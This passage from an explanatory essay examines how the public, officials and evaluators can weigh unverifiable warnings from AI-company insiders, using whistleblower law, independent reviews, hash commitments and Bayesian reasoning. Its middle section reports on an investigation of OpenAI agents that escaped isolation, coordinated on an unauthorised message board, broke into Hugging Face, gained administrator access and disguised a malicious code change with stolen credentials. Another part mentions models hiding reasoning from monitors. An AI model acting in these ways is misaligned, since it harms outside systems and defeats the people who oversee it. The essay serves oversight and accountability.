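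But we can't assume that the 96% of staff who hadn't signed *Pacing the Frontier* opposed it. They had less than a day to sign before Trask counted, many may not have seen it, and some may have agreed about the danger but distrusted the US government. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on prominent people, and much more than 4% of those signed. Some employees also knew little that would help them judge. The signatories include a recruiter and several people in sales, whose signatures are some evidence of opinion at the company but not much evidence about its models.

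Signing was also riskier for some employees than for others. Anthropic's chief executive signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so their employees had little reason to expect punishment. Some may have found it awkward not to sign. Employees of Google and Meta had less protection. Meta declined to comment for *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), and Google didn't immediately reply. A signature from an employee of either company is probably better evidence of sincerity than one from an Anthropic employee. The much higher share at Anthropic might mean that its staff were more worried, or only that it was easier for them to say so. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, so many people evidently saw some risk in signing.

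The text also commits its signatories to very little. They agreed that there was "a real risk" of AI improving faster than people could understand or control it, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They did not ask for a pause, and The Decoder reports in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) that they didn't agree on what should follow. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, for example, wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive.

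Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, complained that the letter was "softpedaling". He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that escape and hack other companies, while some signatories meant the end of humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the wording was "maximally ambiguous on purpose", and defended it as a way to get more signatures. He may be right that it does, but the ambiguity also makes each signature weaker evidence. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign as readily as one who puts it at 50%. Suppose 80% of insiders would accept such wording if the danger were large, and 60% if it were small. One signature would then raise a listener's estimate of the chance that the danger is large from 10% to only about 13%.

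Everyone signed the same text, so their shared wording is no evidence that they had noticed the same things. The comments some signers added are more useful. Dawn Song of Meta cited two sets of tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, in which AI agents found and exploited real software vulnerabilities. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that the recent pace of progress had shocked him even after three years of evaluating what models can do. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said he used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wished they were harder. Song, Rahtz and Penington each drew on different work. Song's comment is the easiest to check because other people can repeat the tests.

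The letter may also have encouraged later warnings. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, signed to help create "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. An employee who had feared being the only worried person at work could now see hundreds of colleagues' names. That makes it easier to speak up, but the next few warnings are then less independent of one another.

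### People who know one another

Even insiders at rival companies may not have formed their opinions independently. Many people who worry about AI read the same research, have the same friends and move between the same few employers. Nanda worked at Anthropic before joining Google DeepMind, and Coxon went from OpenAI to Anthropic. Insiders may also be reacting to the same news. Only a week before the July letter, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

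Some people also appear in more than one episode. Nanda and Daniel Ziegler signed both letters. Coxon and Hubinger both signed in July, so they had already endorsed the same concern when Hubinger supported Coxon in September. Anyone who treats each episode as a new group of alarmed insiders will count some people twice.

Anonymity makes it harder to tell whether sources are independent. If the more than two dozen people behind Axios's November report were all passing on the results of their three teams, each of which had tested different models, there would be only three independent observations, and the probability of danger would be 75% on the figures used here. If they were all relying on the same internal memo, it would be 25%, however many of them there were. The reporter could check by asking each source how they knew, without publishing any names.

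Agreement is most useful when it comes from people who would rather have disagreed. Suppose a company would admit to a problem 20% of the time if the problem were real, and 1% of the time if it weren't. A single admission would then raise a listener's estimate of the probability that the problem is real from 10% to 69%, nearly as much as three independent warnings would. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face was an admission of this kind, because it was embarrassing and exposed the company to legal trouble. Its endorsement of *Pacing the Frontier* doesn't count as one, because a company might want to slow its rivals down even if it thought the danger was small.

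A reluctant individual can be informative too. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, thought that deliberately pacing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed anyway because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race", would presumably have signed almost any letter in favour of slowing down. Sawyer's signature is therefore more informative about whether governments should prepare.

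## Can the evidence be checked without being published?

Even when many insiders agree, the public can't see their evidence, but someone else may be able to check it on the public's behalf. A trusted recipient is a person or body, such as an inspector general, a regulator or a journalist, that is allowed to see confidential evidence and report on it to others. An insider can't exaggerate as easily to someone who can check the evidence, so the public mainly has to judge how well it was checked.

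### What a trusted recipient needs

An insider or a company can share only the documents that suit them, so whoever receives the documents needs to be able to ask for the rest. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says outside investigators of an AI incident should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

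The recipient's independence also matters. A body that relies on the company for money or future access has a reason to be lenient, while one that relies on campaigners for donations has a reason to be harsh.

The recipient must then be free to say something useful about the evidence, without having to reveal it. In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, and METR publicly assessed how much Anthropic had cut and whether its stated reasons were good (METR, 2026). Readers therefore no longer had to take Anthropic's word that the cuts were reasonable, though they still couldn't see the missing passages.

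### Three claims that officials took seriously

In August 2019 an American intelligence officer complained that President Donald Trump was using his office to get Ukraine to interfere in the 2020 election. Much of the complaint concerned a July phone call between Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, which the officer had not heard. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies, Michael Atkinson, had 14 days to assess the complaint. He found that it appeared credible, although he noted some signs that the officer favoured a rival candidate. He did not ask for the record of the call. In September the White House released that record, which showed Trump asking Zelensky to look into Joe Biden and his son. The record confirmed the complaint's central claim, whereas Atkinson, without it, could only assess whether the claim was credible.

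David Grusch, a former intelligence officer, said in 2023 that the US government had secretly recovered craft of non-human origin. News reports stressed that the intelligence inspector general had found his complaint credible and urgent. But the law firm that had represented him said this finding concerned his claim that officials had wrongly concealed information from Congress. The complaint had not covered the specifics he later described in public.

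In March 2024 a Pentagon office that investigates unexplained sightings published a historical review. It found no evidence that the government had recovered or copied alien technology, and attributed the claims largely to a group of believers repeating one another's reports. Because the accusations were partly against the Pentagon itself, people who already distrusted it had little reason to change their minds.

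"Curveball" was the code name of Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer who told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The Germans would not let American officials question him, but passed on almost 100 reports of his claims. The only American official who met him before the 2003 invasion came away with doubts. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, nevertheless presented the laboratories to the UN Security Council as fact. A presidential commission found in 2005 that nearly all the intelligence about the laboratories had come from Curveball and that he had made it up. Analysts had believed him partly because his accounts were detailed and technically plausible.

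An official who calls a claim credible may therefore mean only that it is consistent, comes from someone who could know, and would matter if true. An inspector general with two weeks can seldom do much more than apply this test. It is a sensible way to decide whether to investigate further, but many false claims would pass it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an official who checks only for plausibility would call 90% of true warnings credible, but also 50% of false ones. That official is 1.8 times as likely to call a warning credible if it is true than if it is false, so a listener who put the danger at 25% after hearing the warning should raise that to about 38%. If the official had instead read the test records, and would still endorse 90% of true warnings but only 5% of false ones, the ratio would be 18 and the estimate would rise to about 86%. Both officials might publicly call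 the warning "credible", so a listener needs to find out which claim the official assessed and what they read.

### Where an AI insider can take evidence

Some recipients can compel a company to produce records, which matters most when an insider remembers a document but did not take a copy.

| Recipient | What an insider can bring | Can the recipient compel access? |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Dangers of catastrophe and breaches of the state's AI law | Yes, by subpoena or through a lawsuit |
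| New York's attorney general | Lawbreaking and specific dangers to public safety | Yes, when investigating possible lawbreaking |
| The EU's AI Office | Suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act | Yes, including access to test a model |
| A committee of the US Congress | Anything | Yes, if the committee issues a subpoena |
| A single legislator | Anything | No |
| A reporter | Anything | No |
| An outside evaluator | Whatever the agreement with the company allows | No |

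California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. But the new protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Coxon worked on pretraining, so he might well have fallen outside it, and it wouldn't have covered his posts on X in any case.

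California also sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit lets the state demand internal records, although a judge may keep many of them sealed. Until the court rules, the figure of 80 is the state's accusation.

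New York's general whistleblower law may help more people, because it covers former employees and many contractors. It protects reports to a public body about substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. From January 2027, the state's RAISE Act will require large AI developers to report safety incidents, so officials will be able to compare an insider's account with those reports.

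In November 2025 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, opened a channel that lets people report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Since August 2026 EU whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine their providers. A claim that a company hid a dangerous test result might count as reporting a breach, because the Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but a forecast of extinction does not. The law is much less certain to protect an employee in San Francisco from an American employer.

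The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would make it illegal to punish employees for reporting certain dangers to officials or inside the company. Bullock and Arnold point out that it would also cover security weaknesses that could let a foreign country steal a model, and would stop companies from using contracts to remove these rights. It would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups and, as introduced, would not give officials any new power to inspect companies. In June 2025, Bullock and Arnold thought the bill as likely to pass as any AI measure, but it does not appear to have become law. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

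The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already protects insiders who give a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. An employee who thought a company had lied to investors about a safety test could use this protection to approach the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can issue subpoenas. The act is little help to someone whose employer is doing something dangerous but legal.

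A closed briefing avoids some of these limits because legislators can listen to anything, including a hunch. But unless the committee demands documents, they hear only what the speaker chooses to present, and few of them could tell a good safety test from a bad one. If a senator says after the briefing that she is alarmed but can't say why, the public has received another warning it can't verify.

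Reporters can't compel anyone to provide evidence, but they can read documents, show them to experts and publish what they find without the company's permission. Kelsey Piper's 2024 reporting on OpenAI's exit agreements settled the question because she had obtained the agreements, whereas the Axios report of November 2026 cited no internal documents. Sources usually take a bigger legal risk by talking to a reporter than to an official, because most of the protections described above cover only disclosures to officials or through the company's own channels.

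### The METR and Redwood review

OpenAI voluntarily let outsiders examine its records after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two people from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, and the two organizations published a joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on 26 August. The investigators accepted no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

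The investigators worked with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, had used an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal its answers. Someone looking only at Hugging Face's damaged systems would have struggled to establish that aim.

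Access improved during the investigation. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators raised questions about the data, it invited them back twice. On the last visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. These were chosen by a simple search for use of the main message board, which made them a fairer sample because an agent could have used the board without leaving obvious signs of an attack.

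The investigators then checked how complete the transcripts were. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. If the dataset had lacked transcripts for the agents behind 5% of messages, a random sample of 100 would have included at least one of those messages about 99% of the time.

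But the check could only find authors missing from the transcripts, not messages missing from the board. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board's contents, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held them. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the records in any important way, but could not rule it out.

OpenAI also decided which questions were in scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. METR reports that OpenAI allowed it to look back to 26 June, but that nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent another attack. The review is good evidence of what the agents did, but it couldn't show whether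 OpenAI had ignored earlier signs of trouble, which an insider alleging recklessness would most want checked.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and cut some context about how the main model had been trained. According to a statement on the front page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. METR stood by its findings, but acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

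Investigators with a legal right to enter would have had less reason to worry about being invited back. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* on the forum LessWrong called for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. If companies wouldn't grant it, the reader wanted legislation to compel them to do so after sufficiently serious incidents.

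The three investigators also could not read all the evidence themselves, because there were more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the reading to AI assistants running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. These assistants made mistakes and tended to accept the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the assistant's summary did not make the deception clear. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

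OpenAI says in its own account of the attack, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, that the outside assessment informed its analysis. METR and Redwood did not see that report before it was published and did not check its claims. A company can easily benefit if readers think independent investigators have approved everything it says about an incident, when they have approved only their own report.

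### Evaluators inside the companies

The METR and Redwood investigators arrived after the damage was done. An embedded evaluator works inside a company for longer and can watch a model while it is still in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier. Apollo tests models for deception and would be one of the evaluators, so it had an interest in the idea. However, the main model in the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, which supports its argument.

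Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two unnamed sources who said that on 5 October both companies were still negotiating for strict control over publication. The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

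On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees could see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors, though the terms differ a good deal.

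| Evaluator and company | Access | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models and records | OpenAI can ask for redactions and must confirm in writing some of what staff say |
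| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected safety tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Anthropic has kept much of its promise with METR, but not yet with its other evaluators, which have narrower access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI has not yet given what Altman pledged. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

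The agreements also affect whether evaluators could confirm the warning from Axios's sources, who said in November that advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning from monitors. One of Apollo's four questions at OpenAI is whether monitors could detect reasoning about subverting the company's controls, so its report may provide evidence on this. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about that model. If it found that the sources were right about the model, its full findings would go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the public might hear nothing about them.

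Evaluators have less freedom to publish what staff tell them than what they find in records. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless the company formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. This prevents evaluators from publishing rumors as findings, but it also gives the company some control over whether they can publish the account of an insider who has no documents.

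Employees may be reluctant to talk at all. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, two of the safety researchers OpenAI fired, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the fired employees had broken its rules on sensitive information. In a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Balesni said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help only if employees trusted that the interviews were private.

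The evaluators also differ in how independent they are. Anthropic named Accenture, through its AI business Faculty, as its first embedded evaluator, and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so outsiders would at least learn where the company didn't want anyone to look.

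Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these arrangements "may not amount to much" without enough access, resources and influence over decisions. Even with all three, evaluators couldn't confirm or refute a forecast such as Coxon's.

### How a hash commitment works

An insider who can't yet show a document to anyone can use a hash function to prove later that it existed. A hash function is a standard calculation that turns any file into a short code. One widely used function, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters. The word "hello" gives a code that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same code, but nobody knows a practical way to work out an unknown file from its code, or to find two files with the same code.

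Suppose a researcher writes a memo on 7 December 2026. It says that a model hid its reasoning in 14 of 200 tests, and that she expects her company to release it by March without fixing the problem. She could then:

1. Add a long string of random characters to the end of the memo and save the file.
2. Run the file through SHA-256 and copy the code.
3. Publish the code that day somewhere that she can't backdate, such as a public timestamping service.
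4. Keep the file exactly as it is, because changing a single comma would change the code.
5. Release the file when it is safe to do so, so that anyone can run the same calculation and compare the codes.

If the codes match, the memo existed in exactly that form by 7 December, so the company can't accuse her of adding the prediction after the March release.

The random characters stop the company from working out which internal document she copied. Without them, it could calculate the hash of every file it held, find the one that matched the hash she published, and check who had opened that file. She would also need legal advice before keeping a company document at all, since hiding its contents behind a hash doesn't make it lawful to take.

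The matching code doesn't show that the model hid its reasoning in 14 tests. She could have invented the figure on 7 December or misread the results. Before she releases the memo, the code shows even less, because nobody can tell the code for a damning memo from the code for a blank page. The commitment would be more useful if she also promised to release the memo by a certain date or show it to a named regulator, because a bluffer would then have to break the promise or produce the blank page.

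She could also cheat by making many commitments. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. She could write a memo for each set, publish all the codes under different names, and later reveal only the memo that got everything right. This is harder to do if she publishes a single code under her own name and states that it is her only one.

Anthropic used hash commitments for undisclosed software flaws in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found flaws in widely used programs, and Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that more than 99% of them were still unpatched at the time. Anthropic therefore described some flaws that maintainers had already fixed, published hashes of the details of many others, and said it would reveal those details once the flaws were fixed.

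When Anthropic releases those details, readers can check that it had written them down by April and did not improve them afterwards. They can then run the old version of the program to see whether the flaw was real and how much damage it could do. Meanwhile, the maintainers who receive Anthropic's reports can judge the flaws, which makes them trusted recipients too.

The researcher with the memo would find it harder to prove her claim, because outsiders can't download an unreleased model and repeat her 200 tests. She could give the memo to California's attorney general and publish the code on the same day. If the attorney general then obtained the company's test records, he could compare them with the memo and announce whether the memo behind the code was accurate, without publishing any of it.

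## How should a listener weigh such a warning and act on it?

Outside evaluators take months, so a legislator may have to respond to a warning before anyone has checked it. People disagree about who should have to prove what in the meantime.

### The burden of proof

One position is that claims without evidence shouldn't change policy. A company can't rebut an accusation without details, and voters can't judge a law based only on something an official heard in private. If unsupported warnings changed policy, more people would make them, including people who wanted to hurt a rival or a former employer. Legislators who know that something is wrong but not what it is may also regulate the wrong thing. Lorenz probably had this in mind when she predicted terrible policy after Coxon's thread.

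The opposing view is that demanding proof from people who are forbidden to give it rewards secrecy. The company writes the confidentiality agreement, owns the documents and chooses what to publish. If nobody acts without documents, the company gains by withholding more of them, especially damning ones. Waiting for proof also leaves the public exposed to the risk while the company carries on.

Forlini has some sympathy with both. She thinks a more specific warning from Coxon might already have changed something, but she rejects the view that he did more harm than good.

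The case for demanding proof is strongest when the response is expensive, such as halting a company's work, and weakest when the response costs little and would produce the missing evidence, such as an inspection. So a listener should decide how far to believe a warning separately from what to do about it.

### Hume on testimony

The Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote in *Of Miracles* that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". He thought we should trust witnesses less when they are few, contradict each other, have a doubtful character or an interest in what they say, or speak either hesitantly or too vehemently. He also thought unusual reports deserve less trust. His maxim is that no testimony can establish a miracle unless it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false.

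Hume reserved the word "miracle" for violations of the laws of nature, and an AI catastrophe wouldn't violate any. His advice about miracles is therefore a poor reason to dismiss every warning of extinction, even though a mistake always seems likelier because no technology has ever killed everyone and people have often been wrong about the end of the world. A better comparison is his Indian prince, who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume says that the prince reasoned justly, because nothing in his experience resembled frost, but the prince was still wrong. People who follow Hume's advice will believe less nonsense, but they will also be slow to believe true reports of anything new.

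The maxim also has a technical flaw, which Millican (2025) illustrates with a lottery in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*. Suppose there are 1,000 tickets, and a newspaper that prints the right winning number 99% of the time reports that your ticket has won. Under the maxim, you should not believe the report, because the chance of a misprint (1%) was higher than your chance of winning (0.1%). But a random misprint would name your ticket only once in 999 times, so the report is 99% likely to be true. Millican repairs the maxim by comparing the chance of the event with the chance of a false report of that particular event.

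False warnings that AI is dangerous in some general way are common, so a listener learns little from another general warning. An honest mistake is much less likely to produce a report that a model disabled a particular safeguard on a particular day. But a liar can choose whatever details suit him, so specific details are better evidence against a mistake than against a lie.

Millican thinks Hume's most important insight was that base rates matter. If a genetic condition affects one person in a million and a test for it is right 99.9% of the time, then among a million people, about 1,000 healthy ones will test positive, along with the one who is ill. A listener who considers only how reliable an insider is ignores the base rate, just like a patient who considers only how accurate the test is.

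### How a layperson can judge an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He suggests comparing the two experts' arguments, interests and track records, how many other experts agree with each, and how other experts rate their competence.

A novice usually can't check experts' arguments, but Goldman thinks watching them debate can still help. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. This clue is misleading when confidentiality stops an insider from answering a company's objections, so a listener should give the company little credit for winning such a debate.

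A speaker's interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The drug companies' researchers needn't have lied to produce this difference. A listener who discounts an insider's warning because the insider holds a grudge should therefore also discount a company's reassurance about its own model.

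Goldman uses probability theory to argue that a follower's agreement adds no evidence if the follower would have agreed just as readily had the leader been wrong. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the claim isn't true in general and that the proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A listener can avoid much of this dispute by asking each person what they saw themselves.

According to Goldman, an expert's past success may be the best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may later become one that anybody can check. He gives the example of a predicted solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. An ordinary person today can only guess whether the prediction is right, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether the eclipse happens.

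Some philosophers doubt that laypeople can judge experts well. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that in some cases, judging the experts won't reliably give people better-justified beliefs. Listeners therefore have good reason to check how much an estimate changes when its assumptions change.

### Weighing one warning from start to finish

Suppose an engineer called Anna resigns from an AI company. She says that its newest model can switch off the monitoring software meant to keep it out of customers' networks, but she can't show the test results. She adds that the company's leaders don't care who gets hurt. (Anna, her company and all the figures below are invented.)

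Her main claim is about what a system can do, so someone with access could check it by repeating the test. Her remark about the leaders is a separate claim, and a listener should set it aside, because even a proven flaw would be weak evidence of what the leaders care about.

The listener then needs a starting estimate from public evidence. Suppose outsiders have tested 50 comparable models and found a flaw like this in two. That gives a probability of 4%, or odds of 1 to 24. If the listener has already used public break-ins by AI models to reach this figure, they shouldn't raise it again when Anna mentions the same break-ins.

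Next, the listener estimates how likely Anna would be to give this warning if the flaw were real, and how likely she would be to give it if the flaw were not real. The listener revises both estimates as they learn more about her.

| What the listener learns | Chance of her warning if the flaw is real | Chance if it is not | Ratio | Probability of the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She worked at the company | 40% | 20% | 2 | 8% |
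| She ran the tests herself | 60% | 20% | 3 | 11% |
| Her manager had refused her a promotion before the tests | 60% | 30% | 2 | 8% |
| She gave up $400,000 in shares | 60% | 20% | 3 | 11% |
| Her earlier dated predictions about models mostly came true | 60% | 15% | 4 | 14% |

Running the tests made her more likely to notice a real flaw. The grievance makes a false alarm more likely, the lost shares make an insincere one less likely, and her good record makes an honest mistake less likely. (A grievance or a sacrifice could also change how often people warn of real flaws, but the table leaves that out.)

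Each row replaces the one above it, because all five describe the same warning. A listener who multiplied the five ratios would get 144 and put the probability of a flaw at 86%. This mistake is easy to make because each fact about Anna feels like new evidence.

A second engineer, who tested the monitoring in a different way, says that Anna is right. If there was a 50% chance he would say so when the flaw was real and a 25% chance when it wasn't, the listener can double the odds, because the engineer made his own observation. The odds become 8 to 24, or a probability of 25%. Two other colleagues say they believe Anna but know only what she told them, so their support doesn't change the odds. Neither does the company's reply that it takes safety very seriously, because it would say that whether or not the flaw was real.

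The 25% is only as reliable as the figures used to calculate it. With a starting estimate of 2%, the same evidence would give 14%, and with 8% it would give 41%. A listener who can't choose between those starting estimates should treat the answer as a range from 14% to 41% and check whether the decision would be the same at both ends.

### When a belief justifies action

A response is worth its cost if it prevents more harm, on average, than it costs. The harm it prevents depends on the probability of the danger, the size of the loss and how often the response would avert that loss. So a listener should act when:

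probability > cost ÷ (effectiveness × loss)

Suppose that if Anna is right and nobody acts, the model will cause a break-in that costs $1 billion. An inspection costs $2 million and has a 20% chance of averting the loss. Halting work on the model costs $300 million and has a 60% chance.

Inspection: $2 million ÷ (0.2 × $1 billion) = 1%

Halt: $300 million ÷ (0.6 × $1 billion) = 50%

A listener who gives the warning a 25% chance of being right should support the inspection but not the halt. On average, the inspection would save $50 million and cost $2 million, while the halt would save $150 million and cost $300 million. The uncertainty about the starting estimate doesn't change this conclusion, because 14% and 41% both fall between the two thresholds.

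The inspection may also change what the listener believes. Suppose inspectors find 90% of real flaws and wrongly report a flaw in 10% of sound models. If they report a flaw, the probability that it is real rises from 25% to 75%, and a halt becomes worthwhile unless the company can fix the problem more cheaply. If they find nothing, the probability of a flaw falls below 4%. In this example, people are right to demand proof before a halt but not before an inspection.

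If the chance of real danger is exactly 1%, on average 99 of every 100 inspections would find none, but the 100 together would prevent $200 million in damage, which is what they would cost.

The effectiveness of a halt is often the hardest figure to estimate. If a halt averted the loss only 30% of the time, the threshold would be 100%, so a halt would be only just justified even if the danger were certain. The parties will also disagree about the threshold, because the company pays for most of the delay and other people suffer most of the harm from a break-in.

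### Can a claim of extinction justify anything?

The formula gives strange results when the possible loss is everyone's life. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, the loss is $80 quadrillion. A $300 million halt with a 60% chance of preventing that loss would be worthwhile if the probability were above about 1 in 160 million. Almost nobody could be that sure a stranger was wrong, so it seems that any speaker could obtain any response by mentioning extinction.

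Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger will keep his word, which still makes the promise worth 100 days on average, so he hands over the wallet. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's original version, as the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* describes it, a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless the victim gives him five dollars. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger gives Pascal's descendant a pile of academic writing about humanity's future, which is uncomfortably close to some real arguments about AI.

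Baumann (2009), in a reply to Bostrom, points out that the mugger names his reward only after Pascal has settled on a probability, so he can always name a reward large enough to make the deal look worthwhile. Pascal was more careful earlier in the dialogue, when he said that a promise of 20,000 livres was much less likely to be kept than a promise of 100. A listener should likewise hear the whole claim before deciding how likely it is.

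But this solves the problem only if the probability falls as fast as the stakes rise. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty" to ensure this, by treating a story as less probable the more people one person's choice would affect. According to an archived Wikipedia article, *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that it might penalise claims probable enough to act on. The objection is serious for AI, since the people who decide whether to release a very powerful model might affect billions of others.

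A forum post, *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, says that the version of Pascal's mugging that involves a threat disappears if people commit in advance to ignoring blackmail. This doesn't help with insiders' warnings, because insiders aren't threatening to cause the disaster themselves.

Another reply is that tiny probabilities exist on both sides. Halting AI might save humanity, but it might also doom humanity by delaying a defence against some future plague. Without evidence either way, these possibilities roughly cancel out. Good evidence for one of them upsets that balance, so the reply works against a bluffer but not against someone with a strong case.

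Most insiders who warn of extinction aren't talking about tiny probabilities. Hubinger, for example, put it above 10%. People who accept a figure like that have an ordinary reason to take precautions, as they would to insure a house, but they already had that reason before the latest insider spoke.

Enormous stakes also lower the threshold for every response. The same calculation that supports a halt would support a crash programme to build a safe system before a reckless rival builds a dangerous one, and a company can't do both. The listener therefore has to compare the responses with one another instead of comparing each with doing nothing. A halt at one company might achieve little if its rivals continued, and the same $300 million would pay for 150 inspections. A listener can accept that extinction would be almost infinitely bad and still refuse the speaker's particular request.

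A legislator also has a practical reason to refuse. If legislators gave in to every warning of extinction, everyone who wanted something would soon issue one, and such warnings would no longer be evidence of anything.

A legislator facing a 25% chance of a $1 billion loss can order a $2 million inspection without first settling what to do about a tiny chance of a vast loss. This reasoning leaves that question open.

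### Why an authority shouldn't respond only to reports

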